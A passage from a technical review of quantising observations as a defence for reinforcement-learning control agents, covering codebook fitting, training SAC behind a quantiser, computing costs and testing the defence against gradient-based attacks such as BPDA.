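| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.08–0.20; 0.28–0.72; 0.96 | 0.14, 0.416, 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.416, 0.96 | 0.278, 0.688 | 0.08–0.20; 0.28–0.40; 0.72–0.96 | 0.14, 0.34, 0.84 |
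| 3 | 0.14, 0.34, 0.84 | 0.24, 0.59 | no change | no change |

Two of the three learned points fall among the eight crowded readings and are 0.20 apart, compared with 0.50 for the even levels. The third point, 0.84, represents both 0.72 and 0.96 but isn't close to either.

Different starting points can give a different codebook. With starting points of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, the first assignment puts all eight low readings in one group and puts 0.72 and 0.96 in groups of their own. The means are 0.24, 0.72 and 0.96, and the procedure stops. The next table compares both results with the evenly spaced levels. Its last column shows how many readings an attacker with a budget of 0.06 could push into another cell.

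| Codebook | Total squared error | Shortest distance from a reading to an edge | Readings at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even levels: 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.247 | 0.03 | 3 |
| k-means from the even levels: 0.14, 0.34, 0.84 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 2 |
| k-means from 0.2, 0.7, 1.0: 0.24, 0.72, 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.08 | 0 |

K-means minimises reconstruction error (the squared distances), not vulnerability. The codebook 0.14, 0.34, 0.84 has the lowest possible error, while 0.24, 0.72, 0.96 has more than twice as much but is less vulnerable to an attacker with this budget. Splitting the eight crowded readings into two groups reduces the squared error by 0.080, while separating 0.72 from 0.96 reduces it by only 0.029. The codebook with the lowest error therefore has an edge at 0.24, among the crowded readings, with readings 0.04 away on both sides.

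The same tendency holds for larger codebooks. A classical result in signal processing is that when one coordinate has many points, the widths of the best cells are inversely proportional to the cube root of the data density, so cells are half as wide where the data are eight times as dense. Most inputs therefore fall in the narrowest cells, which are the easiest to leave, but crossing an edge there changes the output less. In the example, crossing the edge at 0.24 moves the output by 0.20, while crossing the edge between 0.24 and 0.72 moves it by 0.48.

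### One codebook per coordinate

The learned quantiser in the control studies comes from the VQ-VAE, a neural network that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) to compress and generate images, video and speech. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest point in a codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the image. In one experiment, a colour photograph of 128 × 128 pixels became a 32 × 32 grid in which each cell held one of 512 codebook points, using about 1/43 of the original bits. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the photographs.

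Two squared-error terms in the training loss adapt the encoder and the codebook to each other. One moves each quantisation point towards the encoder outputs assigned to it, much as k-means does. The other moves the encoder outputs towards their assigned points.

Luu and colleagues removed the encoder and decoder and applied the quantiser directly to the observations, one coordinate at a time. Each of the D coordinates has its own codebook of K numbers. To fit the points, they minimise

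L = (1 / DK) Σ_d Σ_k (1 / N_dk) Σ_i (s_i − c_dk)²

Here c_dk is point k of coordinate d, and the innermost sum runs over the N_dk readings in the batch that lie nearest to that point. Differentiating the loss shows what one update does. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, each point moves as follows:

c_dk → c_dk + (2η / DK) × (mean of its readings − c_dk)

Each update therefore moves a point part of the way to the mean of its readings, whereas k-means moves it all the way. In round 1 of the worked example, the middle point was at 0.5 and the mean of its readings was 0.416. Moving a tenth of the distance would put the point at 0.4916. Because the loss divides by N_dk, a point with three readings moves at the same rate as a point with three hundred.

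A point with no readings assigned to it does not move. If it starts outside the range of the data, it may stay unused throughout training, leaving the codebook with fewer than K points in use. Starting the points at actual readings makes this less likely, and a builder can also move an unused point into a crowded cell.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) replaces the codebook loss with an update from the appendix of van den Oord and colleagues' paper. For each point, the program stores running averages of the number of inputs assigned to it and of their sum. The point's new position is the sum divided by the number. Old inputs gradually lose their weight, so the points can follow data that change over time. Such changes are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where a better policy leads the robot into different states.

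Luu and colleagues used small codebooks. When the agent learned by acting, the codebook size K was 8 or 16 for the robots and 4 for two Atari games. When the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, they tried sizes of 8, 12 and 16, and went up to 32 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Larger codebooks gave less protection, and very small ones reduced performance on unperturbed observations.

The VQ-VAE uses the same codebook for every position in its grid. Luu and colleagues tried the equivalent for sensor readings in Walker2d and Reacher, using one set of K numbers for all coordinates. Clean performance and robustness both fell. They attribute this to the lack of an encoder, without which the readings cannot adapt to the codebook and a few shared numbers have to fit every sensor.

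Shared quantisation points can fit some quantities very badly. Suppose half the numbers are torso heights, evenly spread between 1.0 and 1.4 metres, and the other half are velocities, evenly spread between −4 and 4 metres per second. With eight shared points, minimising squared error leaves only about one point for the heights, because the velocities' wider range contributes far more to the error. Every height then becomes the same number, and the agent cannot tell a crouch from a stretch. If height had its own eight points, its cells would be five centimetres wide.

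### Codebooks of complete observations

Luu and colleagues use the name "vector quantisation" for both the per-coordinate method just described, which is strictly scalar quantisation, and the method in their study of whole-vector codebooks. Both studies also call the resulting agent "SAC-VQ", after the training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). Because the methods differ, comparing their codebook sizes (8 in one study and 100,000 in the other) doesn't show which quantiser is finer.

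The whole-vector codebook minimises the k-means objective directly:

minimise over C and p: Σ_i ‖s_i − C p_i‖²

The columns of the matrix C are the K quantisation points. Each p_i has K entries, all zero except for a single 1 that picks the point nearest to observation s_i. The procedure is the same as in the worked example, but with vectors instead of numbers.

Distances between vectors depend on the units of their components. If velocities vary by several units and angles by a few tenths, the velocities almost entirely determine which point is nearest, and the angles are quantised very coarsely. The objective has no weights to correct this, so anyone who wants the sensors to count equally has to rescale their readings before fitting.

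A whole-vector codebook needs many points because every possible output needs its own entry. In Walker2d, which has 17 coordinates, a codebook of 100,000 points stores 1.7 million numbers and has 100,000 possible outputs. Storing eight levels for each coordinate separately takes 136 numbers and allows 8¹⁷ outputs, about 2 quadrillion. If the codebook's K points formed a regular grid over the whole space, the number of levels for each of the d coordinates would be the d-th root of K. The table gives this figure for each task, along with the number of training steps per codebook point.

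| Task | Coordinates | K per coordinate | K for whole vectors | Equivalent grid levels | Training steps per whole-vector point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 16 | 300,000 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Reacher | 11 | 8 | 200,000 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Hopper | 11 | 16 | 500,000 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 8 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Ant | 111 | 16 | 500,000 | 1.1 | 6 |

Covering every combination of ten levels per sensor would take 10¹⁷ points for Walker2d. For Ant, half a million points are not enough for even two levels per sensor. The agents can still act because a trained robot visits only a tiny part of the space. Its joints move together in a repeating gait, and k-means places the points along that gait. If the gait varied in only three independent ways, 100,000 points would give about 46 levels for each.

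The last column suggests that some of these codebooks barely group observations. In Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole, training lasts 200,000 steps and so produces about 200,000 observations, fewer than the 300,000 points in the codebook. Storing each observation as its own point could reduce the objective to zero. The quantiser would then replace a new observation with the most similar one from training, and the size of its cells would depend on how densely the training observations were packed. Raising K further would change nothing. This may partly explain why robustness in Reacher, where K equals the number of training steps, hardly varied across the codebook sizes that Luu and colleagues tried.

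They advise starting with a small codebook and enlarging it until robustness and computing time are in balance. A larger codebook takes longer to search because each observation is compared with every point in it. In Ant, training took 10.5 hours per million steps with the quantiser and 5.3 without it, whereas the per-coordinate version added only about 5% to training time in Walker2d. It is unclear why they report choosing a codebook size of 100,000 for Walker2d when the sizes they list for the search start at 200,000.

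### Colour codebooks

An image has too many coordinates for a whole-vector codebook. Chen and colleagues instead treat each pixel as a vector of three numbers, its red, green and blue values, and use one codebook of colours for all pixels in all images. They want the colours to be far apart, so that a perturbation cannot easily turn one into another, and also representative enough for a classifier to work on the quantised images. Common clustering algorithms such as k-means do not guarantee the distance, so Chen and colleagues designed a greedy algorithm that enforces it:

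1. Count how often each colour occurs in the training images.
2. Add the most frequent colour to the codebook.
3. Delete every pixel within a distance r of that colour, measured by the channel that differs most.
4. Repeat until the codebook has K colours.

Suppose the pixels are grey, with 500 at level 0, 300 at level 10, 80 at level 128, 200 at level 250 and 400 at level 255. With r = 64 and K = 3, the algorithm picks 0 and deletes level 10, picks 255 and deletes level 250, and then picks 128. With r = 5, the algorithm does not delete level 10 after picking 0, so the codebook becomes 0, 255 and 10. A small r allows points so close together that a perturbation of a few levels can move a pixel from one to the other.

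The minimum distance r between points gives a guarantee that k-means lacks. Suppose the quantiser also uses the largest channel difference to find the nearest colour, and a pixel lies at distance a from its point. After a perturbation of ε, the pixel is at most a + ε from that point and more than r − a − ε from any other, so its tolerance radius is at least r/2 − a. With r = 64, a pixel 10 levels from its point keeps that point under any perturbation of up to 22 levels, while with r = 16, a pixel 8 levels away has no guarantee.

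A larger codebook requires a smaller r. At r = 64, at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 colours can be far enough apart, because two colours in the same quarter of the range in every channel are too close. Chen and colleagues used r = 64 for up to 10 colours, 48 for 50 colours and 16 for 100 to 500.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the greedy algorithm picked colours along the grey line, where red, green and blue are equal. This leaves strong colours with no quantisation point nearby, and the greys are not well separated from their surroundings either. The choice of greys may be partly because Chen and colleagues count only exact matches, so a thousand pixels in a thousand slightly different blues count for less than ten pixels of one grey. The general form of the algorithm can count similar colours together, but they chose the simplest version.

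The other method, k-medoids, resembles k-means but requires every quantisation point to be an actual pixel from the data, called a medoid. It starts with K random pixels, tries replacing each medoid with every other pixel, and keeps a replacement if it reduces the total distance, measured as the sum of absolute differences in the three channels. Followed literally, a single pass over the 51 million training pixels of CIFAR-10 with 300 medoids would test about 15 billion replacements, so a builder would have to use a sample or counts of distinct colours.

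Chen and colleagues also tried k-means but left out its results because it is sensitive to outliers and performed worse. K-means minimises squared distances, which gives outliers more weight. For the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.3, which is not close to any of them, while the medoid is 0.1. Chen and colleagues do not report how much worse k-means was, and their finding is about pixels. Both control studies fit their points by squared error, so we don't yet know whether medoids would suit sensor readings better.

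### Which observations belong together

Researchers used quantisers in reinforcement learning well before anyone proposed them as a defence. Early algorithms stored the value of each state in a table, which is impossible when states are continuous. State aggregation solves this by treating a group of similar states as one. Luu and colleagues trace the use of whole-vector quantisation for this purpose to work that Fernández and Borrajo published in a robot-soccer volume in 2000. Luu and colleagues believe their own work is the first to transform observations as a defence in reinforcement learning.

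Researchers in this older field also used criteria other than distance. *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) lists methods that group states with similar rewards and transitions, and others that group states with the same best action. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends grouping states whose expected future costs are similar. Grouping by distance alone risks perceptual aliasing, which *Model-Free Episodic Control with State Aggregation* (2020) describes as merging very similar states that require different actions. For example, a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right produce almost the same reading, but the cart has to move in opposite directions.

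The quantisers in both control studies can have this problem, because their objectives contain only distances between readings. One way to avoid it is to quantise features that the agent's network has learned, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022) does to make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret. Training the policy tends to bring states with a similar role close together in the network, so distance between features is a better guide than distance between readings. But the perturbation then passes through part of the network before it reaches the quantiser, and that part may enlarge it.

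Grouping by action also creates a weakness under attack. A codebook that separates left from right needs a boundary where the pole is upright, and a well-trained agent keeps the pole close to upright almost all the time. Most readings therefore lie near that boundary, where a very small perturbation is enough to reverse the cart's direction.

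## Training an agent behind the quantiser

Luu and colleagues fit the codebook while training the policy, because a robot's observations change as its policy improves. The agent therefore has to learn from quantised observations while the codebook is still changing.

### The training loop

The underlying algorithm for the robots is SAC, which trains a policy and two critics, networks that estimate Q. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates because a single learned Q tends to be too high. It also adds a small bonus for random actions to encourage exploration. It keeps past experience in a replay buffer and draws a random sample, called a minibatch, for each update.

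With a quantiser q in front of the policy, the algorithm that Luu and colleagues give for whole-vector codebooks and bit-depth reduction repeats these steps:

1. Act. In state s, draw an action a from π(q(s)). The simulator returns a reward r and the next state s′.
2. Store s, a, r and s′ in the replay buffer, with both states unquantised.
3. Draw a minibatch from the buffer.
4. Update the critics. For each stored transition, draw an action a′ from π(q(s′)) and move Q(s, a) towards r + γ[min Q(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | q(s′))], where min takes the lower of the two estimates and β sets the size of the randomness bonus.
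5. Update the policy. Draw a new action a from π(q(s)) and adjust the policy's weights to raise min Q(s, a) − β log π(a | q(s)).
6. Update the codebook. Bit-depth reduction skips this step.

The replay buffer needs to store raw observations because the codebook will have changed by the time the algorithm samples them again, and a stored quantisation point may be a value the quantiser no longer produces. Fixed levels avoid this problem. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites earlier work that quantised observations to save buffer memory with almost no loss of return.

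Luu and colleagues use the straight-through estimator for the quantiser, but that choice should make no difference to this training loop. No trainable parameters come before the quantiser and the codebook has its own loss, so the policy update needs gradients only for the policy's own weights.

At deployment, the program quantises each observation with the frozen codebook and passes the result to the policy. If the codebook kept learning, an attacker could feed it false readings and gradually move its points to harmful positions. Any other running statistics also need to be frozen. For example, Kresse and Lampert rescale each sensor's readings by a running mean and standard deviation during training, and hold both fixed at evaluation.

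### Why the critics receive raw readings

The loop above quantises only the policy's input. Luu and colleagues don't explain why they leave the critics' input raw, but a small example suggests a reason.

Suppose one cell contains two states, L and R, and the robot is in L on 70% of its visits to the cell. Pushing left is worth 10 in L and 5 in R, while pushing right is worth 4 in L and 9 in R. The policy has to treat both states alike, so it learns to push left, which is worth 8.5 on average, against 5.5 for pushing right. An earlier decision that always leads to R is therefore worth 5, ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, because the policy pushes left there. Critics that received only quantised observations could not distinguish R from L and would value that decision at 8.5, so the policy would learn to make it too often. Critics that receive the raw observation can learn the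 correct value.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It compares two algorithms that differ only in whether the critic receives the full state, and shows that giving it the full state removes the error-bound terms that come from treating different states as the same. The proof assumes a finite set of states and critics that are linear in their features, so it supports the choice in SAC only by analogy.

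*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) traces the arrangement to image-based robot learning, where the policy received an image and the critic received the simulator's state. Lambrechts and colleagues note that such critics can bias the policy's training. The risk arises when the policy relies on a memory of past observations that the critic lacks. Here the policy uses only the present observation, and the critic's raw observation determines the quantised one, so the critic has all the information the policy uses.

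A precise critic also helps a Min Q attacker, who searches for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(q(ŝ))). The quantiser interrupts the gradient only between ŝ and the policy. Quantising the critic's input as well would only make the attacker's estimate of the harm less accurate. It would not interrupt the gradient anywhere else, because s stays fixed during the search.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks a SAC agent that has no quantiser in the same way, by computing gradients from the critic back through the policy to the observation. A deployed robot doesn't need its critics, so the owner can delete them. The attacker then has to learn a new Q function, as Robust Sarsa does.

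### A codebook that lags behind the policy

An untrained controller in Walker2d keeps falling over. Suppose this spreads the torso's tilt evenly between −1 and 1 radian, and a codebook with K = 8 adapts to that range, with points at ±0.125, ±0.375, ±0.625 and ±0.875. A good controller might keep the tilt within 0.1 radians of upright. The quantiser would then map every tilt reading to −0.125 or 0.125, so the policy would receive only the direction of the lean, and the boundary between those two points, at 0, would lie in the middle of the data.

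The old codebook also protects less well than a refitted one would. If the new readings are evenly spread, the old codebook multiplies a small push by 1.25, by the formula for average displacement. Eight points refitted to the narrower range would lie 0.025 apart and reduce the factor to about 0.88.

The codebook updates move the points towards the new data, but possibly too slowly. Under plain gradient descent, each update of a per-coordinate codebook moves a point a fraction 2η/DK of the way to its target. With the 17 coordinates of Walker2d, K = 8 and a step size of 0.0003, a point needs about 157,000 updates to cover half the distance. The replay buffer adds to the delay by mixing old observations with new ones. A buffer of a million transitions, the size Kresse and Lampert use, would still hold every early failure at the end of a 200,000-step run.

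In their study of per-coordinate codebooks, Luu and colleagues multiply the codebook loss by a scale that depends on the critics' estimates:

scale = (average of |Q| over the minibatch) / α

α is 30 for Hopper and 60 for the other tasks. A walking robot's Q values rise as it improves, so later observations move the quantisation points faster than earlier ones do.

The undefended Walker2d controller earns a reward of about 6.2 per step, which gives a Q of about 620 at γ = 0.99 and a scale of about 10. A beginner that earns 1 per step and falls after 20 steps has an average Q of about 10 and a scale of about 0.17. By this rough calculation, the beginner's codebook would need about 900,000 updates to cover half the distance, and the skilled controller's would need about 15,000. Hopper's undefended controller earns only about 3.5 per step, but its α is smaller, so its final scale is similar,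 at about 12.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser that most SAC implementations use, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels a constant scale almost completely, so the scale would affect the quantisation points mainly while the scale itself was changing. Raising the codebook's learning rate is a more direct way to speed up its updates under Adam.

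The scale can also shrink as the agent improves, which slows the codebook's updates. Rewards in Reacher are penalties, so a better policy has Q values closer to zero, apart from the randomness bonus. Ranking policies by recent return instead of the absolute size of Q would avoid this.

Removing the scale changes both the points' average speed and how that speed varies during training. To find out whether this variation matters, a builder would also need a run with a constant scale of the same average size.

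### Keeping points in use

Slow updates are a greater problem for whole-vector codebooks. In a minibatch of 256 observations, a per-coordinate point that covers 2% of the readings has a 99% chance of receiving at least one. In a codebook of 100,000 whole vectors, each update can move at most 256 points, so the average point moves at most once every 390 updates, and the data may have moved away from it in the meantime.

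*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this leaves points permanently unused in image models. The analysis starts with a codebook that fits the encoder's outputs, then considers a training update on one image. The update moves the point assigned to that image, but it also changes the encoder, which shifts the outputs for all other images. Some outputs cross into other cells, and their old points, which have not moved, may never receive another input. An agent that quantises raw observations has no encoder, but a change in its policy can shift the data similarly.

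Larger minibatches help because more points move at each update. Lu and colleagues also propose moving the points that an input does not select. Each moves towards the input with weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the input and σ sets the range of the effect. With σ = 0.25, the weight is 0.14 at a distance of 0.5 but practically zero at a distance of 2, so a small σ cannot bring back a point that is far from the data.

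A simpler method replaces rarely used points with random inputs from the current minibatch. *NSVQ* (2026) uses replacement alongside a rule for tracking changes in the encoder, mainly to correct that rule's errors early in training, when the data change fastest.

These methods aim to improve image reconstruction, where an unused point is wasted capacity. In a defence, however, using more points can reduce protection. In the earlier example with two clusters of readings, two learned points protected far better than four. Unused points are therefore a problem only if the policy needs the extra resolution.

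### Fixed levels with a learned range

Kresse and Lampert trained SAC controllers for small, low-power chips. They quantised the observations, the network's weights and its internal values to evenly spaced levels rather than using a learned codebook. The quantiser's only learned quantity is the range s. At three bits, the levels run from −s to 0.75s in steps of s/4. The program sets s from a high percentile of the inputs during a 300-step warm-up and then adjusts it by gradient descent.

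The program normalises the sensor readings before quantising them, so even these levels move in physical units. If the standard deviation of a joint's velocity halves, so does the gap between its levels. Each sensor's eight levels therefore shift with its mean and scale with its standard deviation, but they cannot adapt to clusters in the data.

Kresse and Lampert looked for the smallest controllers whose average return stayed within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. These needed three bits per sensor in Walker2d and Ant, four in Humanoid, six in Hopper and eight in HalfCheetah. In Walker2d, three bits give each sensor eight levels, the same number as in the per-coordinate codebook of Luu and colleagues. The networks also differed in size and weight precision, so the bit counts don't isolate how precise the observations must be for each task.

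When a quantised controller performed worse than its full-precision counterpart, input quantisation was usually the main limit. Kresse and Lampert attribute this to the first layer, which cannot tell apart two sensor readings that have been rounded to the same value.

They also suggest that rounding during training changes the policy. Nearly identical states can round to different values, so a policy earns a high return only if it acts sensibly on both. Their controllers tolerated random sensor noise at least as well as full-precision ones, which fits this explanation. But the noise was not adversarial, and the low-precision weights may have contributed to the tolerance.

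*iQRL*, a method for learning from fewer trials, quantises the features that an encoder produces from the observation to fixed levels. The encoder learns to use these levels, so the codebook doesn't have to adapt to the data.

### Learning from recordings

An agent can also learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting during training. The training observations then don't change as the policy learns, so the builder can run k-means to completion, try several starting points and freeze the codebook before the policy's first update.

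At deployment, the new policy may reach states that the recordings lack. Suppose the recorded robot never walks faster than 2 metres per second, and the highest quantisation point for speed is 1.9. If the new policy reaches 3 metres per second, the quantiser still outputs 1.9, so the policy receives the same speed reading as it would at 2. An unquantised policy would also be outside its training data, but its input would reflect the higher speed.

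If 90% of the recorded observations come from low-return episodes and the policy learns to imitate the other 10%, most of the codebook covers situations the policy will seldom meet. Giving observations from high-return episodes more weight in k-means would make the codebook finer in the situations the policy should meet most often, but would leave less resolution for recovering from mistakes.

Before deployment, the builder can hold back some of the best episodes from the fitting data and measure how far their observations are from the nearest quantisation point. If the distance is much larger than in the fitting data, the points may not represent new observations well. Running the policy in a simulator, if one exists, is a better test because it produces the policy's own observations.

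### Time and memory

Luu and colleagues timed the defences in Ant on a single V100 graphics card.

| Defence | Training, hours per million steps | Evaluation, seconds per 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 91 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 5.38 | 91.5 |
| Whole-vector codebook | 10.54 | 109.5 |
| Denoiser | 5.28, plus 15–20 minutes in total | 92.5 |

The whole-vector codebook adds about 16 hours to training over three million steps, the length of the Ant runs. The extra time at deployment is only 18.5 seconds over 50 episodes, or less than 0.4 milliseconds per step if each episode lasts 1000 steps.

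Training takes more computation because each step quantises a whole minibatch. For a minibatch of 256 transitions, the program quantises 512 stored states and the current one. Comparing each state with half a million points of 111 numbers takes about 28 billion coordinate comparisons. A per-coordinate codebook with K = 16 needs fewer than a million, which is consistent with its roughly 5% increase in training time.

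In Hopper, training with the whole-vector codebook took about 2.5 times as long as with bit-depth reduction. Luu and colleagues say that the difference grows with the number of coordinates, but in Ant, which has ten times as many as Hopper, the ratio was only 1.96. Ant's simulation may take longer to run, which would make the quantiser a smaller share of the total training time.

Memory could matter more on a real robot. At four bytes per number, the Ant codebook takes 222 megabytes, while the per-coordinate version takes about 7 kilobytes. The chip that Kresse and Lampert target has about 0.1 megabytes of block memory.

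### Adding smoothness or adversarial training

A builder can combine a quantiser with robust training, because the quantiser changes the policy's input and robust training changes the policy's weights. But the perturbation budget should be chosen with the bin width in mind. In Hopper, where the bin width is twice ε, a box of size ε around a quantised observation contains no other quantisation level, so a smoothness penalty within that box would apply only to inputs that the policy never receives.

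The penalty should instead compare π(q(s)) with π(q(ŝ)), where ŝ comes from the box around the raw observation. The penalty is zero when no permitted perturbation can push s out of its cell, so training concentrates on observations near a cell edge. Finding the worst ŝ by gradient search requires the straight-through estimate. For bit-depth reduction, a simpler option is to enlarge the box around q(s) to w × ⌈ε/w⌉, the furthest a permitted perturbation can move one reading after quantising.

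In adversarial training, the program perturbs the raw observation and quantises the result before the policy acts on it. The buffer should then store both the true and the perturbed observation. The critics learn from the true observation, as in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, while the policy receives the perturbed one after quantisation.

The codebook should learn only from true observations. Otherwise, perturbed observations fill the gaps between clusters and draw quantisation points into them. Some older methods would cause this by default. For example, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes one that periodically adds perturbed states to the replay buffer, and the codebook learns from the same buffer.

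Attacking a controller from the start of training can stop it from learning to walk, so it seems safer to train it behind the quantiser first and introduce attacks later with a small budget. The codebook can stay frozen in this second stage so that the policy only has to adapt to the attacks.

### Signs that training is going wrong

A builder should also train an agent without the quantiser as a reference. For the agent trained with the quantiser, the builder should record the return on unperturbed observations, the share of quantisation points in use, and the average distance between recent observations and the points they are mapped to.

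| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return stays below the reference throughout | Cells are too wide for the task | A smaller w or larger K, starting with the sensors that lose most detail |
| Clean return rises and then falls, while the distance grows | The codebook lags behind the policy | Faster codebook updates or more recent data |
| Many points are unused and clean return is low | Poor starting points or drift | Replace unused points with recent observations |
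| Many points are unused but clean return is normal | K is larger than the task needs | Leave them, or reduce K to save time |
| Return swings widely from one evaluation to the next | The codebook changes faster than the policy can adapt | Slower codebook updates, or freeze the codebook for the last part of training |

SAC can be unstable even without a quantiser, so a builder should compare several runs with and without one before attributing instability to the codebook. If freezing the codebook stops the swings, changes to it during training probably caused them.

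## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

A quantised agent may keep its return under attack either because no permitted perturbation does much harm or because the attack fails to find the harmful ones. Quantisation makes such failures likely, because most attacks in control follow gradients and the gradient through a quantiser is zero almost everywhere.

### How a gradient attack stalls

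The earlier codebook {0, 0.2, 0.5} turns a reading of 0.31 into 0.2. The next cell edge is at 0.35, and a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker report anything from 0.26 to 0.36. If the attacker's loss is four times the value the policy receives, reporting 0.36 changes that value to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.8 to 2.0. A plain gradient attack never finds this increase. Small changes around 0.31 leave the output at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and the reading stays at 0.31 however many steps the attack takes.

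Gradient masking occurs when a model gives an attacker no useful gradients, although harmful inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven seemed robust because they masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

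The paper lists signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does more damage than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does no more damage.
- An unlimited budget still leaves some inputs correctly classified.

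A tester who sees none of these signs still has no proof of robustness, because the list may not cover every case of masking.

### The real quantiser forward, a smooth stand-in backward

The standard remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real quantiser when computing the model's output, but uses a smooth function in its place when computing gradients. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

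∇ₓ f(q(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = q(x)

This is the straight-through estimate, which gives a slope of 4 at 0.31 in the example. With a step size of 0.025, the first step moves the reading to 0.335, which the quantiser still maps to 0.2. The second moves it to 0.36, which the quantiser maps to 0.5, raising the loss from 0.8 to 2.0.

The attack has to keep the real quantiser in the forward pass. If it uses the identity in both passes, it ignores the quantiser and becomes the grey-box attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both passes was either completely ineffective or many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass.

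Chen and colleagues use a stand-in that resembles the quantiser more closely, an average of the quantisation points weighted by distance:

g(x) = Σₜ cₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

The number α sets how quickly a point's weight falls with distance. As α grows, g approaches the quantiser. The table gives the result for the reading 0.31.

| α | Weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 | g(0.31) | Slope of g |
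|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.330, 0.336, 0.334 | 0.234 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.085, 0.631, 0.284 | 0.268 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.000, 0.9997, 0.0003 | 0.2001 | 0.020 |

At α = 0.1, g is close to the plain average of the three points and hardly changes with the reading. At α = 100, it is nearly flat except close to an edge. If α is larger still, the computer rounds every weight but one to zero, and the attack stalls again.

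Chen and colleagues set α to 10 for handwritten digits and clothing images, and to 0.1 for colour photographs. They give the budgets for photographs in brightness levels from 0 to 255. If they measure distances in the same units, an α of 0.1 is equivalent to about 25 for brightness scaled from 0 to 1, so the stand-in is sharper for photographs than for the other images.

For a quantiser that treats each coordinate separately, the choice of stand-in has a limited effect, because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the loss gradient in each coordinate. The slope of g is never negative, so wherever it is above zero, the attacker takes the same step as with the identity.

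Beyond the outermost quantisation points, however, the slope of g is exactly zero, because moving the reading changes all the distances equally. Pixel levels that include 0 and 1 avoid this, but learned points usually lie inside the range of the data. With eight learned points on evenly spread data, an eighth of the readings lie beyond the outermost points. Using the identity instead of g, or squaring the distances in g, gives the attack a nonzero slope there.

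The choice of stand-in matters more when the codebook quantises whole vectors. With the identity as the stand-in, the attack may push the observation in a direction where no other quantisation point lies. A weighted average steers the attack towards directions in which the nearby points differ.

### Two ways to stall even with a stand-in

The loss jumps when a reading crosses an edge, so the last step of a search may not be the most harmful. Suppose the loss at 0.5 is still 2.0 but slopes downwards there. After reaching 0.36, the attacker follows the slope back to 0.335, then steps forward again. A tester who keeps only the final reading would report harm if the search stopped after ten steps, but none if it stopped after eleven. The tester should therefore keep the most harmful reading found during the search.

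Action Diff cannot start at the true observation, where its gradient is zero. With a quantiser, the gradient is zero at every starting point in the true observation's cell, and the identity stand-in does not help. With bit-depth reduction, a random start usually falls outside that cell. In Walker2d with a bin width of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, a random start moves at least one of the 17 readings to a different level about 99% of the time, if the readings are independent and evenly spread. A whole-vector codebook has larger cells, so many random starts may stay in the original one. The tester can instead search for observations that push the action towards a chosen target, since that loss has a non-zero gradient from the start.

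### How earlier defences fared

Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues' method of rounding pixels or smoothing the image, failed an early test of this kind. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for perturbations using the network without rounding, and checked after every step whether the rounded image fooled the network. They repeated the search from random starting points and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives the average Euclidean size of these perturbations for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and the equivalent root-mean-square change per pixel value in brightness levels out of 255.

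| Images | Rounding | Average size | Levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | none (8 bits) | 1.38 | 13 |
| MNIST digits | 2 bits | 1.69 | 15 |
| MNIST digits | 1 bit | 3.86 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | none (8 bits) | 0.214 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 bits | 0.945 | 4.3 |

The attack succeeded on at least 99% of the images in every row. It had no fixed perturbation budget, so perturbation size measures the defence better than the success rate does. By that measure rounding helped, since the attacker needed perturbations nearly three times as large for one-bit digits and more than four times as large for three-bit photographs. But He and colleagues judged the changes to the photographs still too small to see, and their search may not have found the smallest perturbations that would work.

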